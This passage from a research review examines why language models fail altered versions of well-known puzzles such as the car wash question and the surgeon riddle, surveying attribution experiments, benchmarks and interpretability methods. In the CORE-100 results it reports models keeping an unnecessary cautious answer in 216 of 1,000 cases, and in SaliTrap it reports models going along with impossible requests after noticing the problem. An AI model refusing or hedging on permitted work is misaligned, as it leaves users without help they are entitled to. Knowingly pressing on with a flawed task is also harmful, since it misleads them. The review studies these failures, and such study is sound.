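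These results cover a case that Malek and colleagues did not test, the original problem in unfamiliar words, although for different puzzles. They suggest that the models solved the originals largely because of the familiar vocabulary. They also make failures on altered puzzles harder to interpret, because if a model can't solve a problem in unfamiliar words, the familiar words can't have suppressed an ability to solve it. The evidence comes from two puzzles, with three variants for each kind of replacement, and from models that are now old.

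### Walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user who wanted to wash his car asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although he needed to have the car there to wash it. According to Li and colleagues, the company Opper AI then asked 53 models the same question, and 42 recommended walking on a single try. Only five answered correctly ten times out of ten.

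This trick question is new rather than an altered classic, so there is no older puzzle whose answer a model could have memorized. Models probably favour "walk" because many ordinary texts describe people walking short distances. The model also has to infer from the purpose of the trip that the car must be there, whereas the prompt of the altered river crossing includes the words "three secure separate compartments". The conflict is still similar because a short phrase favours one answer and another part of the prompt rules it out.

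Li and colleagues ran the most relevant attribution experiment so far, on seven open-weight models. Their score is log P(walk) − log P(drive), so a positive value means the model prefers "walk", the wrong answer. In six phrasings of the question, they replaced either the distance or the goal with a mask, with neutral words or with words that contradict the original. The table shows how much each replacement changed the score for the six models that preferred "walk". A negative change is a move towards "drive". The ratio compares the size of the distance effect with that of the goal effect.

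| Model | Score, full question | Distance, neutral text | Distance, contradicting text | Goal, neutral text | Goal, contradicting text | Ratio, neutral | Ratio, contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | −14.9 | −30.3 | +7.5 | +3.5 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | −5.0 | −30.3 | +0.7 | +0.8 | 7.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | −17.1 | −23.8 | +0.9 | +0.7 | 19.0 | 32.6 |
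| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | −5.8 | −10.8 | +0.9 | −0.4 | 6.4 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | −2.7 | −7.7 | +2.3 | +0.8 | 1.2 | 9.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | −1.3 | −3.0 | +0.6 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 14.4 |

The short distance clearly pushes the models towards the wrong answer. Every model moved towards "drive" when the distance was replaced, whatever the replacement text was. With neutral text in its place, four of the six models favour "drive", three of them only slightly, and the other two score about 0.1 and 1.0. Without the short distance, most of the models are close to evenly split on a question that should be easy.

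The size of the effect is much less certain. In the models that preferred "walk", the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal with contradicting text, and 1.2 to 19 times as much with neutral text. In GPT-OSS-120B, the one model that did not prefer "walk", the distance had 4.2 times as much influence as the goal with contradicting text, but only about half as much with neutral text.

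Contradicting the original text by changing a short distance to a long one removes a reason to walk and adds a reason to drive, which partly explains why it has a larger effect than a neutral phrase. The ratio also divides by the goal's effect, which is sometimes as small as 0.2, so small changes in that effect can change the ratio a lot. Li and colleagues now treat the occlusion results as qualitative, which seems right given how much the figures depend on the replacement text.

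If a model uses the goal as a reason to drive, removing the goal should raise the score. The goal columns show this increase with all three kinds of replacement in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.5-27B. In Qwen3-4B, neutral text raised the score by 7.5, so the goal had a considerable effect, but the distance outweighed it. In the other three models, the score rose or fell depending on the replacement, and the occlusion results don't establish whether the goal had any effect.

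An analysis of single words is harder to interpret. An earlier version of the paper reports that words about washing in Qwen3-4B's prompt weakly favoured "drive", while "car" and "vehicle" favoured "walk", which is odd for a question about taking a car somewhere. The labels may describe what happened when the researchers masked the words. If so, the reported effects are reversed, and "car" and "vehicle" favoured "drive". The earlier version also describes the net effect of the goal as near zero because these words cancel out, which is hard to reconcile with the changes of 3.5 to 7.5 for the same model's whole goal phrase.

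### Changing the distance step by step

The distance sweep, which compares the car wash with a coffee shop, avoids some of these problems because all its prompts are normal questions. The table gives the results for the same six models. The last column is the car wash score minus the coffee shop score, averaged over all distances.

| Model | Car wash score at 10 metres | Distance at which "drive" takes over | Average gap to coffee shop |
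|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | about 800 m | −7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.9 | about 2 km | −4.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.8 | about 1 km | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.0 | about 1.5 km | −7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | about 1 km | −13.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | about 3 km | −1.9 |

All six models recommended walking to the car wash when it was close and driving when it was far away, as if the trip were for coffee. But on average, every model leaned more towards driving for the car wash than for coffee. The need to bring the car therefore affected the recommendations, but distance outweighed it.

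Requiring a flat curve is stricter than requiring correct answers. A model whose score stays below zero is right at every distance, even if it becomes more confident about driving as the distance grows. Qwen3.5-27B came within 2.4 of meeting this condition at 10 metres.

The sweep and the occlusion give different estimates of how much the goal matters. In Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the goal in the occlusion changed the score by 0.8 to 2.3, but the average gap between the car wash and the coffee shop in the sweep was 13.4. The two figures measure different things, because the sweep includes very long distances and the coffee shop question changes the destination as well as the purpose, so neither is a definitive measure of the goal's influence.

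The sweep and the use of several replacement texts carry over to altered puzzles, but the numbers don't. In an altered puzzle, the correct answer competes with a published answer that the model may have seen thousands of times, while in the car wash question it competes with a general habit. The result also shows that ordinary associations can produce a confident wrong answer without any famous puzzle behind it, so a wrong answer to an altered puzzle doesn't by itself prove that the model recalled the original, though people often infer that it did.

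### What changed between versions of the paper

Li and colleagues also built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts in which a tempting cue conflicts with an unstated requirement. The cue may be that an option is near, fast or cheap, or that its name sounds right. In one prompt, someone asks for the quickest way to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs and wonders about carrying it alone. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, also graded all the answers.

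The paper first appeared in March 2026, and the researchers have since revised several of its main claims. In the table, a prompt counts as solved under "strict" accuracy only if all ten answers are right.

| Subject | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | The distance has 8.7 to 38 times the influence of the goal | The ratio depends on the replacement text, so the result is qualitative |
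| Overall HOB accuracy | No model exceeds 75% on the strict measure | This figure mixes different kinds of prompts; where the requirement applies, strict accuracy reaches 84.5% |
| Strength of the cue | No consistent effect | In 19 matched scenarios, accuracy rises from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one |
| Removing the requirement | 12 of 14 models do worse, a sign of bias towards the cautious answer | The rewritten prompts changed more than the requirement |
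| Sweeps of time saved and of names | Some models follow the cue and ignore the requirement | These sweeps are not a valid comparison of prompts with and without a requirement |
| Agreement between people and the grading model | Kappa of 0.95 | Kappa of 0.79 in a new check of 300 answers |

(Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

The revised finding on cue strength matters most for attribution. The earlier version found no consistent effect and concluded that the cue and the requirement were not competing. With matched scenarios, accuracy rose steadily as the cue weakened in 12 of the 14 models, as would be expected if the two were competing.

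The evidence that the car wash pattern extends to other situations is now weaker. Two of the additional sweeps still allow a clear comparison, and most models handled both correctly. According to the earlier version, five of the six models reasoned correctly about whether to go to a copy shop or a courthouse for certified documents, and four reasoned correctly about getting a sofa home.

### Testing both sides of a pair

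In HOB's no-requirement version of the car wash question, the user picks up a gift card for a friend's birthday instead of washing a car before a road trip. This changes so many words that a different answer can't be attributed to the requirement alone. To fix this, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a new set of 100 scenarios. Each scenario has an "active" version, in which a requirement rules out the tempting action, and a "removed" version, in which a small edit lifts the requirement. The two versions differ in length by at most two words and have the same goal and answer options. A scenario was included only if human raters preferred opposite answers to its two versions.

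The main measure is *selectivity*:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

Here $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the required action when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ is how often it chooses the same action after the edit removes the requirement. Perfect selectivity is 1. A model that always answers "drive" would get every active version of a walk-or-drive question right but have a selectivity of 0. Ten models answered each prompt seven times in July 2026. The selectivity figures below can be calculated from the two accuracy columns.

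| Model | Active, % correct | Removed, % correct | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 88.3 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 83.3 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 81.6 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7 | 80.8 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1 | 75.1 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4 | 76.3 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 69.4 | 0.61 |
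| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 60.6 | 0.41 |

Ten models and 100 scenarios make 1,000 cases, each judged by the model's most frequent answer. In 720 cases, the model switched correctly between the two versions. In 216, it kept the cautious answer after the edit had made it unnecessary. In 62, it followed the tempting cue both times, which is the car wash error. An attribution study that looked only at the active versions, where the cautious answer is necessary, would miss the more common mistake.

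The car wash is also an unusually hard case. The models got 72.9% of the active versions right when the requirement was that an object be present, compared with at least 92.3% for every other type of requirement. GPT-5.4 scored 47% on presence and 100% on everything else, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on presence as well.

Two further versions of each CORE-100 scenario add a clause to the active one, either a relevant clause, such as the one about the couch's weight, or a matched irrelevant one, such as the one about its cover. The irrelevant clause changed accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points in any model. Compared with it, the relevant clause raised accuracy by 16.1 points in Llama 4 Scout and 12.4 in GPT-OSS-120B, but made hardly any difference in models that were already nearly perfect. The models therefore responded to what the added words meant, and not just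 to having more text. (The benchmark also tests general instructions such as listing the preconditions first, which is a question about fixing the error.)

The answers in CORE-100 are forced choices, so a simple program can score them reliably. Li and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 grade 120 answers to the removed version. It agreed with the program on only 25 when given the notes for the active version, but on all 120 when given neutral instructions. A grading model given notes on the original puzzle could likewise misgrade answers to the altered one.

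CORE-100 also has limits. The researchers used Claude to draft and repair the scenarios, and two of the tested models are Claude models, although neither scored highest. The raters were a fixed group of 22 trained annotators. People prefer one answer in each scenario based on common sense, whereas most altered puzzles have an answer that follows from logic.

Altered-puzzle studies could report how often a model solves both versions of the same puzzle, since average accuracy doesn't show this. In the study by Malek and colleagues, o3 solved 87.6% of the originals and 74.2% of the trivial versions. These averages show only that it solved both versions of between 61.8% and 74.2% of the puzzles.

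## Is the altered detail ignored, or read and overruled?

Suppose a model answers "mother" to the altered surgeon riddle, and removing "is the boy's father" leaves the contrastive score unchanged. The score only measures whether the phrase changed the model's preference for one answer over the other, so the model could have worked out that the surgeon is the father and still have answered from memory.

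### What a score of zero leaves open

Between the prompt and the answer, a model computes a huge number of intermediate values. Let $r$ be one of them, which is 1 if the model has worked out that the surgeon is the father and 0 if it hasn't. Suppose that in unfamiliar wording $r$ is 1 and lowers the contrastive score by 3. At least three things could happen in the familiar wording:

| What the model does in the familiar wording | $r$ | Effect of the detail on the score (invented) | Description |
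|---|---|---|---|
| It never works out that the surgeon is the father | 0 | 0 | Ignored |
| It works this out, but the familiar wording blocks the effect on the answer | 1 | 0 | Overruled |
| It works this out, takes the phrase for a mistake and corrects for it | 1 | −3 + 3 = 0 | Overruled |

Removing the phrase gives a score of 0 in every row. Testing both wordings of the riddle doesn't help either, because all three models produce the same scores on all four prompts. A detail is also overruled when other words outweigh it, but in that case the attribution shows an effect.

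A researcher can test whether $r$ exists by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the model's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though the model may not use it. The model's answer when asked afterwards what the riddle said about the surgeon is weaker evidence, because the model can process the prompt again to answer the question.

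### Recognizing a problem and going ahead

Some replies contain direct evidence of overruling, because the model mentions the problem and then carries on. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. Its benchmark, SaliTrap (July 2026), has 1,145 requests for help with something impossible. In one, a user wants to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, 8 kilograms at a time and for 8 yuan per trip, and asks for the number of trips and the total cost. The arithmetic is easy (38 trips, 304 yuan), but the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel. In another, a user plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their score on an exam they took the day before yesterday.

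These requests are not altered classics, so they have no published answer to memorize. Their numbers prompt the model to calculate. Wu and colleagues also selected the requests to provoke failures. Language models wrote most of them, and four strong models tried them. When a model noticed that a natural-sounding request was impossible, the researchers' software rewrote the request to hide the impossibility better. The researchers then tested twelve models, including these four. The failure rates therefore don't indicate how often such errors happen in ordinary use, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

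Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized the impossibility and declined in only 54.8% of cases. GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, reportedly complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing the trap. That percentage is based on about 584 replies, or 51% of the items, in which the model either mentioned the problem early and complied anyway (44.0% of all items) or noticed it only when deep in the calculation (about 7%). It leaves out the 27.1% of items on which GLM-5.1 recognized the trap and declined. Including them lowers the share to about 56%.

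In the table, the last column makes this correction for every model. It can be calculated from the other three.

| Model | Recognized and declined, % of items | Recognized early but complied, % of items | Reported compliance after recognition, % | Compliance with declined requests included, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8 | 13.5 | 53.1 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 68.2 | 28 |
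| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5 | 13.2 | 51.2 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2 | 21.1 | 70.1 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7 | 22.9 | 67.7 | 37 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1 | 44.0 | 86.2 | 56 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9 | 42.4 | 81.8 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 16.1 | 48.0 | 28 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 63.8 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4 | 33.2 | 78.2 | 58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.1 | 27.8 | 66.8 | 52 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.8 | 23.8 | 66.4 | 53 |

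All the replies in the original denominator are failures, so the reported figure mostly measures how early a failing reply mentions the problem. The published rates are also inconsistent. For GLM-5.1, declining, early recognition with compliance, and "hard failure" (no objection at all) already add up to 99.7%, so the hard-failure rate probably includes the 7% of replies in which the model noticed the problem late. Even with the corrected denominator, overruling is common. Six of the twelve models complied in at least 40% of the cases in which they had noticed the problem.

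Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models still had the relevant knowledge. They took the requests that four models had recognized as impossible but complied with, and asked again in three ways. When they removed the story and asked only whether the underlying statement was feasible, the models objected correctly in 90.1% to 96.5% of cases. When they kept the story but said that it contained an impossible premise, the models did so in 90.4% to 98.9% of cases. A softer hint worked about as well for three models, but Claude Opus 4.6 objected correctly only 60.1% of the time.

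The researchers conclude that the task framing suppresses knowledge the models have. This is nearly true by definition for these cases, since the models' first replies already included the problem. It would have been more informative to repeat the hard failures, in which a model never raised an objection, but the researchers did not. The second and third prompts also make an objection more likely, and the benchmark has no feasible requests, so it can't detect a model that objects to everything.

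Adding an instruction before the request helped considerably. When Wu and colleagues told the models to check first whether the tools and conditions allowed the task, GLM-5.1 declined 57.4% of the requests instead of 25.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro declined 42.5% instead of 13.4%. A warning about a possible hidden premise raised the rates to 47.8% and 34.7%. A two-step format, which told the models to state whether the task was feasible and stop if it wasn't, helped least, raising the rates to 43.8% and 32.1%.

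The two-step format still cut GLM-5.1's hard failures from 27.1% to 0.2%. The model almost always raised the problem but declined fewer than half of the requests, even though the instruction told it to stop. Wu and colleagues suggest that the fixed format sometimes produces a perfunctory verdict that has no effect on what follows. This gap is the best evidence in the study that a model can state a fact and fail to act on it. The test included no feasible requests, so we can't tell whether these instructions would also make models decline feasible ones.

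Requests with more numbers in them had lower rates of declining. Wu and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which each number $j$ takes a load $\lambda_j$ away from the evidence for the trap, $\mu$:

$$\frac{P(\text{declines})}{1-P(\text{declines})} = e^{\mu-\lambda_1-\lambda_2-\dots}$$

This is what outweighing would look like mathematically. But the requests being compared differ in more than the number of distractions, so the comparison doesn't establish that this number causes the failures.

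*TuringSpace* (2026) reports a similar pattern in interactive visual puzzles, where models that reached the correct solution in their reasoning usually did not adopt it. In one puzzle, the player must predict where a falling block will land. A model computed the landing cell and stated it as its conclusion, but then submitted its first choice because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

### Memory and context inside the model

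When a model answers only "mother", the reply contains no remark about the altered detail, so the evidence has to come from inside the model. A researcher can divide the contrastive score among the model's components instead of the phrases of the prompt. In a transformer, each attention head adds a vector to a running total, the *residual stream*, and so does each MLP, a block of neurons that processes one position at a time. The model computes its logits from the final total. If we set aside a normalization step near the end, head $h$ contributes

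$$c_h = o_h \cdot (u_{\text{memory}} - u_{\text{prompt}})$$

to the score. Here $o_h$ is the vector the head adds at the last position, and the two $u$ vectors are the ones that produce the logits for the memorized answer and for the answer given in the prompt. A positive value means that the head favours the memorized answer.

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used this method on prompts that state a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the capital. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with 384 attention heads, they found a "memory head" that consistently favoured answers like "Warsaw" and an "in-context head" that favoured answers like "London".

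The researchers then multiplied the memory head's values by −0.7, which reverses and somewhat shrinks its contribution. On 100 examples in which the model had given the memorized capital, this one change switched 86% of the answers to the city in the prompt. They had used these examples to choose the head and the multiplier, so the figure could be too high. But on all 62,992 combinations of country and city, the same change raised the share of answers from the prompt to 88% and cut memorized answers to 4%.

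Here the model had evidently not ignored the false capital, since changing one head was enough to make the model give it as the answer. A similar competition would fit the results on riddles. Fascendini and colleagues found that the better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. However, a model can copy "London" straight from the prompt, whereas it has to work out what follows from "three secure separate compartments" before it can use that detail. Reversing a head is also a stronger intervention than switching it off. Yu and colleagues had more trouble pushing the model towards memorized answers than towards answers from the prompt, and found that the mechanism did not necessarily carry over to other tasks.

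Researchers have also tried to find which layers memorization depends on, but their results conflict. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) bypassed attention in one layer at a time, so that each token position kept only its own information. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, doing this in the last quarter of the layers greatly reduced word-for-word recitation of training texts and hardly affected scores on general benchmarks. They conclude that memorization depends mainly on attention in later layers, and reasoning on attention in earlier ones.

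Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, claim the reverse, with recall in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the later ones. Disabling the components associated with recall lowered factual accuracy by 15% and reasoning by 2%, while disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. The evidence for this division is thin. It comes from 60 prompts, and the results describe one model, Qwen2.5-7B, although the abstract names three model families. Their check for consistent specialization assigns reasoning to layers 1, 2 and 18, which hardly supports the claim about later layers. Reciting a text and recalling a fact may also depend on different parts of a model, and giving the answer to a well-known riddle could involve either.

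Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern in the residual stream instead. They recorded the vector $h(x)$ at the last token of many questions and subtracted the average for questions that mainly require recall from the average for questions that mainly require reasoning:

$$r = \text{mean}_{\text{reasoning}}\,h(x) - \text{mean}_{\text{recall}}\,h(x)$$

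In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four open families, this direction separated the two kinds of question across subjects, formats and languages. For one Llama model, a question's position along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning it required. Hong and colleagues also changed the vector while the model was running, by adding a multiple of $r$ or removing the part along it. They report that strengthening the direction improved reasoning and reduced cases in which a model relied on memory when it should have reasoned, or vice versa.

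For altered puzzles, one could check whether the altered river crossing lies further towards recall than the same problem in unfamiliar wording, and whether adding $r$ makes the model answer "1". But Hong and colleagues compared different questions, such as arithmetic and general knowledge, rather than two ways of answering the same question, so the direction may describe what a question seems to require more than how the model answers it. A model that works through the seven crossings might score high on reasoning while following a memorized plan.

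### How an attribution graph traces an answer

An *attribution graph* uses smaller units than heads or layers and traces how each affects later ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLPs with 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas or "say a capital".

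For each prompt, the graph links the input words to features, features to other features, and features to the possible next words. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the weight of the link from a feature $s$ to a target $t$ as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the feature is and $w_{s\to t}$ is its linear influence on the target in the replacement model. The researchers then remove weak links and group similar features by hand.

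In the best-known example, the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answers "Austin". The graph contains a two-step route in which "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues checked the two-step route in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

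This is encouraging for the study of altered puzzles because it shows that a familiar association and a chain of inference can be active at the same time, and that an attribution graph can separate them. In the Dallas example both lead to the same answer, but with an altered puzzle they would support different answers.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from the successes. Since the replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, each graph includes "error nodes" for the difference, which nobody can interpret. The graphs also take the attention patterns from the real run as given. So if "is the boy's father" doesn't affect the answer because no attention head passes the information on, the graph will lack a link from the phrase but won't show why the heads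 didn't attend to it.

A missing link can still be informative. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) contains a graph for the word "Wait", which a reasoning model wrote after proposing 70 as the answer to a mathematics problem. The graph showed no meaningful contribution from "70", although one would expect something about that answer to make the model hesitate. The strongest influences were features that promote words of hesitation in general.

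### What a graph of an altered puzzle would have to show

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published attribution graph or other internal analysis of an altered famous riddle. The closest design is in *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which edits a fact, rebuilds the graph with the same features and examines what changed. In tests on 24 edits, the features it picked out seemed to carry knowledge about the new object and not just its name. With a puzzle, a researcher would make the edit in the prompt and compare the graphs for the original and altered versions.

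The river crossing is a better test case than the surgeon riddle, because the word "father" appears in both versions of the riddle and would activate similar features each time. Even for the river crossing, an active feature for "compartments" would prove little, since the word is in the prompt and some feature will respond to it. The researcher has to find features for the conclusion that the compartments let the farmer take everything over at once. The table gives the pattern expected under each explanation when the model wrongly answers "7".

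| Explanation | Features for "everything fits safely" | Links to the answer | Test in the real model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the detail | Inactive | None | Switching the features on moves the answer towards "1" |
| The familiar wording blocks the detail | Active | None, or very weak | Strengthening the features does little until the researcher also suppresses the features for the famous puzzle |
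| Other words outweigh the detail | Active | A link to "1" that is weaker than the links to "7" | Strengthening the features moves the answer towards "1" |
| The model takes the detail for a mistake | Active | A link through features for errors or corrections that supports "7" | Suppressing the error features moves the answer towards "1" |

The features to switch on could come from a run in which the model solves the same problem in unfamiliar wording, such as the version about the lift with three sealed compartments. Lindsey and colleagues took their California features from a prompt about Oakland in the same way.

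It would be easier to prove that a model overruled the altered detail than that it ignored it. One clear set of active features, confirmed by an intervention, is enough to show that the model had drawn the conclusion that follows from the detail. If the researcher finds no such features, they may not be among the 30 million available, or the information may be in the error nodes. A probe that also fails to find the conclusion would strengthen the case that the model ignored the detail, especially if the same probe succeeds on the unfamiliar wording.

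### When the model takes the alteration for a slip

Overruling a detail can be sensible. If someone asks for "Pride and Prejudism", a helpful librarian will find them *Pride and Prejudice*. Similarly, a model that reads "Monday" in the cowboy riddle may answer the question the user probably meant to ask.

How reasonable it is to treat the altered detail as a slip depends on how likely such a slip is. Suppose that 100,000 people type the riddle about the cowboy. If 100 of them change the last day to Monday on purpose, and one in 500 of the others does so by accident, there will be about 200 slips and 100 deliberate changes. The usual answer, about the horse, would then be the better guess. But hardly anyone adds "three secure separate compartments" by accident, so even a handful of deliberate changes would outnumber the slips. If models were making this kind of estimate, they should fail more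 often on one-word changes than on added clauses, other things being equal.

Some of the behaviour that *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* documents is hard to defend in this way. One prompt stated "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", which nobody would write by accident, but a model treated the sentence as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The paper calls this pattern "input distrust" and distinguishes it from two others, in which a model overcomplicates the interpretation or attends to only part of the instructions.

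They also propose a way to measure overruling separately from misreading. In their score, *p-pass@1*, another language model reads the first 15 paragraphs of the reasoning and judges whether the model under test understood the altered condition. Only the runs that pass count:

$$\text{p-pass@1} = \frac{\text{runs that understood the condition and were correct}}{\text{runs that understood the condition}}$$

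On 34 altered competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B understood the altered condition in 75.6% of runs and answered correctly in 59.1% of those. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size, understood it more often (81.8%) but answered correctly in only 49.2% of those runs. Qwen2.5-32B therefore understood the condition and still gave a wrong answer in about 31% of all its runs, and QwQ-32B did so in about 42%. The accuracy figures have margins of error of around 7 points, so the gap between the models is uncertain. The problems are also difficult, so some of the errors may be ordinary mathematical mistakes unrelated to the original problem.

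Mukhopadhyay and colleagues make a similar distinction for single reasoning steps. They label a step "evidence misrepresentation" if it misstates a clue, and "deductive failure" if it draws the wrong conclusion from a correct premise. Separate counts would help distinguish misreading from overruling, but their overall figure combines steps with correct and incorrect premises, which together make up roughly 25% to 35% of all steps in 50 solutions. Their automated grader also agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time.

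Some failures probably occur because the model treats the altered detail as a mistake and answers the original riddle. If this explained most failures, Yan and colleagues' note that the wording was intentional would have prevented many more of them. A model can also flag a possible mistake in its answer. The reply "If you meant Sunday, the horse is called Sunday; as written, he stayed one night" would serve both users who made a mistake and users who intended the change.

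### How far the comparison with the Moses illusion goes

Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the Moses illusion, in which people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, also occurred in early or smaller language models. They think the surgeon error has broadly the same explanation, a learned answer that comes too quickly.

People are more likely to miss a wrong word when it is close in meaning to the right one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives the example of Snoopy, the dog in the comic strip *Peanuts*. Many people don't notice when a question calls him a cat, but they are more likely to notice if it calls him a mouse. Psychologists infer that readers accept a partial match between a sentence and what they remember. The researchers gave ChatGPT and Vicuna, an early open model, trivia questions containing the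 correct word, a wrong word close to it or a more distant one, and told the models to reply "wrong" if they found an error.

The same design would suit altered puzzles. If a partial match causes the failure, a model should overlook "Monday" in place of "Sunday" more often than a change further from the original in meaning. The altered versions would all need the same correct answer, so that only the distance in meaning varies.

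The comparison is weaker in other respects. "Two" is the right answer to the question about Noah that the speaker presumably meant to ask, whereas an altered puzzle is a consistent question with its own answer. Errors on altered riddles also seem to have lasted longer in models. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) tested models on new questions of the Moses type, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. According to its full title, the human-like biases disappeared in GPT-4. Much later models still fail on altered riddles. People, by contrast, solved most of the altered riddles in Fascendini and colleagues' study, and Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less vulnerable to the surgeon riddle than models.

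People who answer "two" in the Moses illusion haven't noticed the wrong name, so the illusion can only explain cases in which the model overlooked the change. But one model quoted the phrase about ants that "randomly pick the clockwise direction" before reinterpreting it, and GLM-5.1 went along with about 500 impossible requests after pointing out the problem.

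## What changes when the model reasons before it answers?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It gives them more to examine, but it also makes the final answer harder to attribute to the puzzle, because the model computes that answer from its own reasoning as well as from the prompt. For a prompt $x$, a chain $c$ and an answer $a$,

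$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, c)$$

The prompt affects both factors on the right. Ordinary attribution changes only the prompt and keeps the reasoning chain the model wrote, so it measures only the prompt's effect on the second factor.

As an invented example, suppose that 70% of a model's reasoning chains for the altered surgeon riddle conclude "mother", and that this share rises to 95% when neutral words replace "is the boy's father". In both versions, the final answer matches the chain's conclusion 99% of the time. If the researcher uses the same chain for both versions, and it concludes "mother", the probability of that answer is 99% with or without the detail, so the detail scores zero. When the model instead writes new chains for each version, replacing the detail raises the probability of "mother" from about 70% to 94%.

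To measure how much of the attribution score falls on the chain, Ye and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT, an open Google model, solve the task about adding or doubling step by step, and attributed only the final answer. The chain received most of the score under only one of the four methods, removal, at 82.1%. Its share was 42.9% under integrated gradients, 35.4% under gradient norm and 23.0% under gradient × input. These figures also depend on how one combines token scores. When the researchers used the highest score instead of the sum, the share for integrated gradients fell to 7.5%.

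All four methods were worse at finding the decisive example when the model reasoned before answering. Removal ranked that example in the top two in only 17.4% of cases, slightly below the 20% expected by chance. These low rankings may still be accurate, because the example may have little direct effect on the answer once the rule appears in the reasoning.

### Tracing the answer back in two steps

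A researcher can get around the problem by choosing an earlier target. The first step is to find the sentence in which the memorized answer first appears or the altered detail drops out. The second is to cut the chain just before that sentence and attribute the sentence to the prompt, as if it were the answer. If $c_{<k}$ is the chain before sentence $k$, the contrastive score becomes

$$\log P(\text{wrong sentence} \mid x, c_{<k}) - \log P(\text{right sentence} \mid x, c_{<k})$$

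Mukhopadhyay and colleagues print replies to a puzzle about ants that "randomly pick the clockwise direction". One reply is easy to analyze because it drops the altered detail in its first sentence, where it treats each ant as "flipping a fair coin", so no earlier reasoning can receive the attribution score. Another is harder because it quotes the phrase about the clockwise direction before reinterpreting it. If the researcher removes "clockwise" from the prompt, a copy remains in the reply, and each copy hides the effect of removing the other, as happens with redundant trigger phrases. The researcher has to cut the reasoning chain before the quotation or remove both copies.

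Other methods keep the final answer as the target and add up the indirect routes to it. The method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* scores the influences on every token the model writes, including the influence of earlier tokens in the chain, and then passes these influences along to the answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that process images as well as text. If $W$ is the table of direct scores, $W^2$ covers the routes with one intermediate token, $W^3$ those with two, and so on. Leaving aside any weighting, the total is

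$$R = W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots$$

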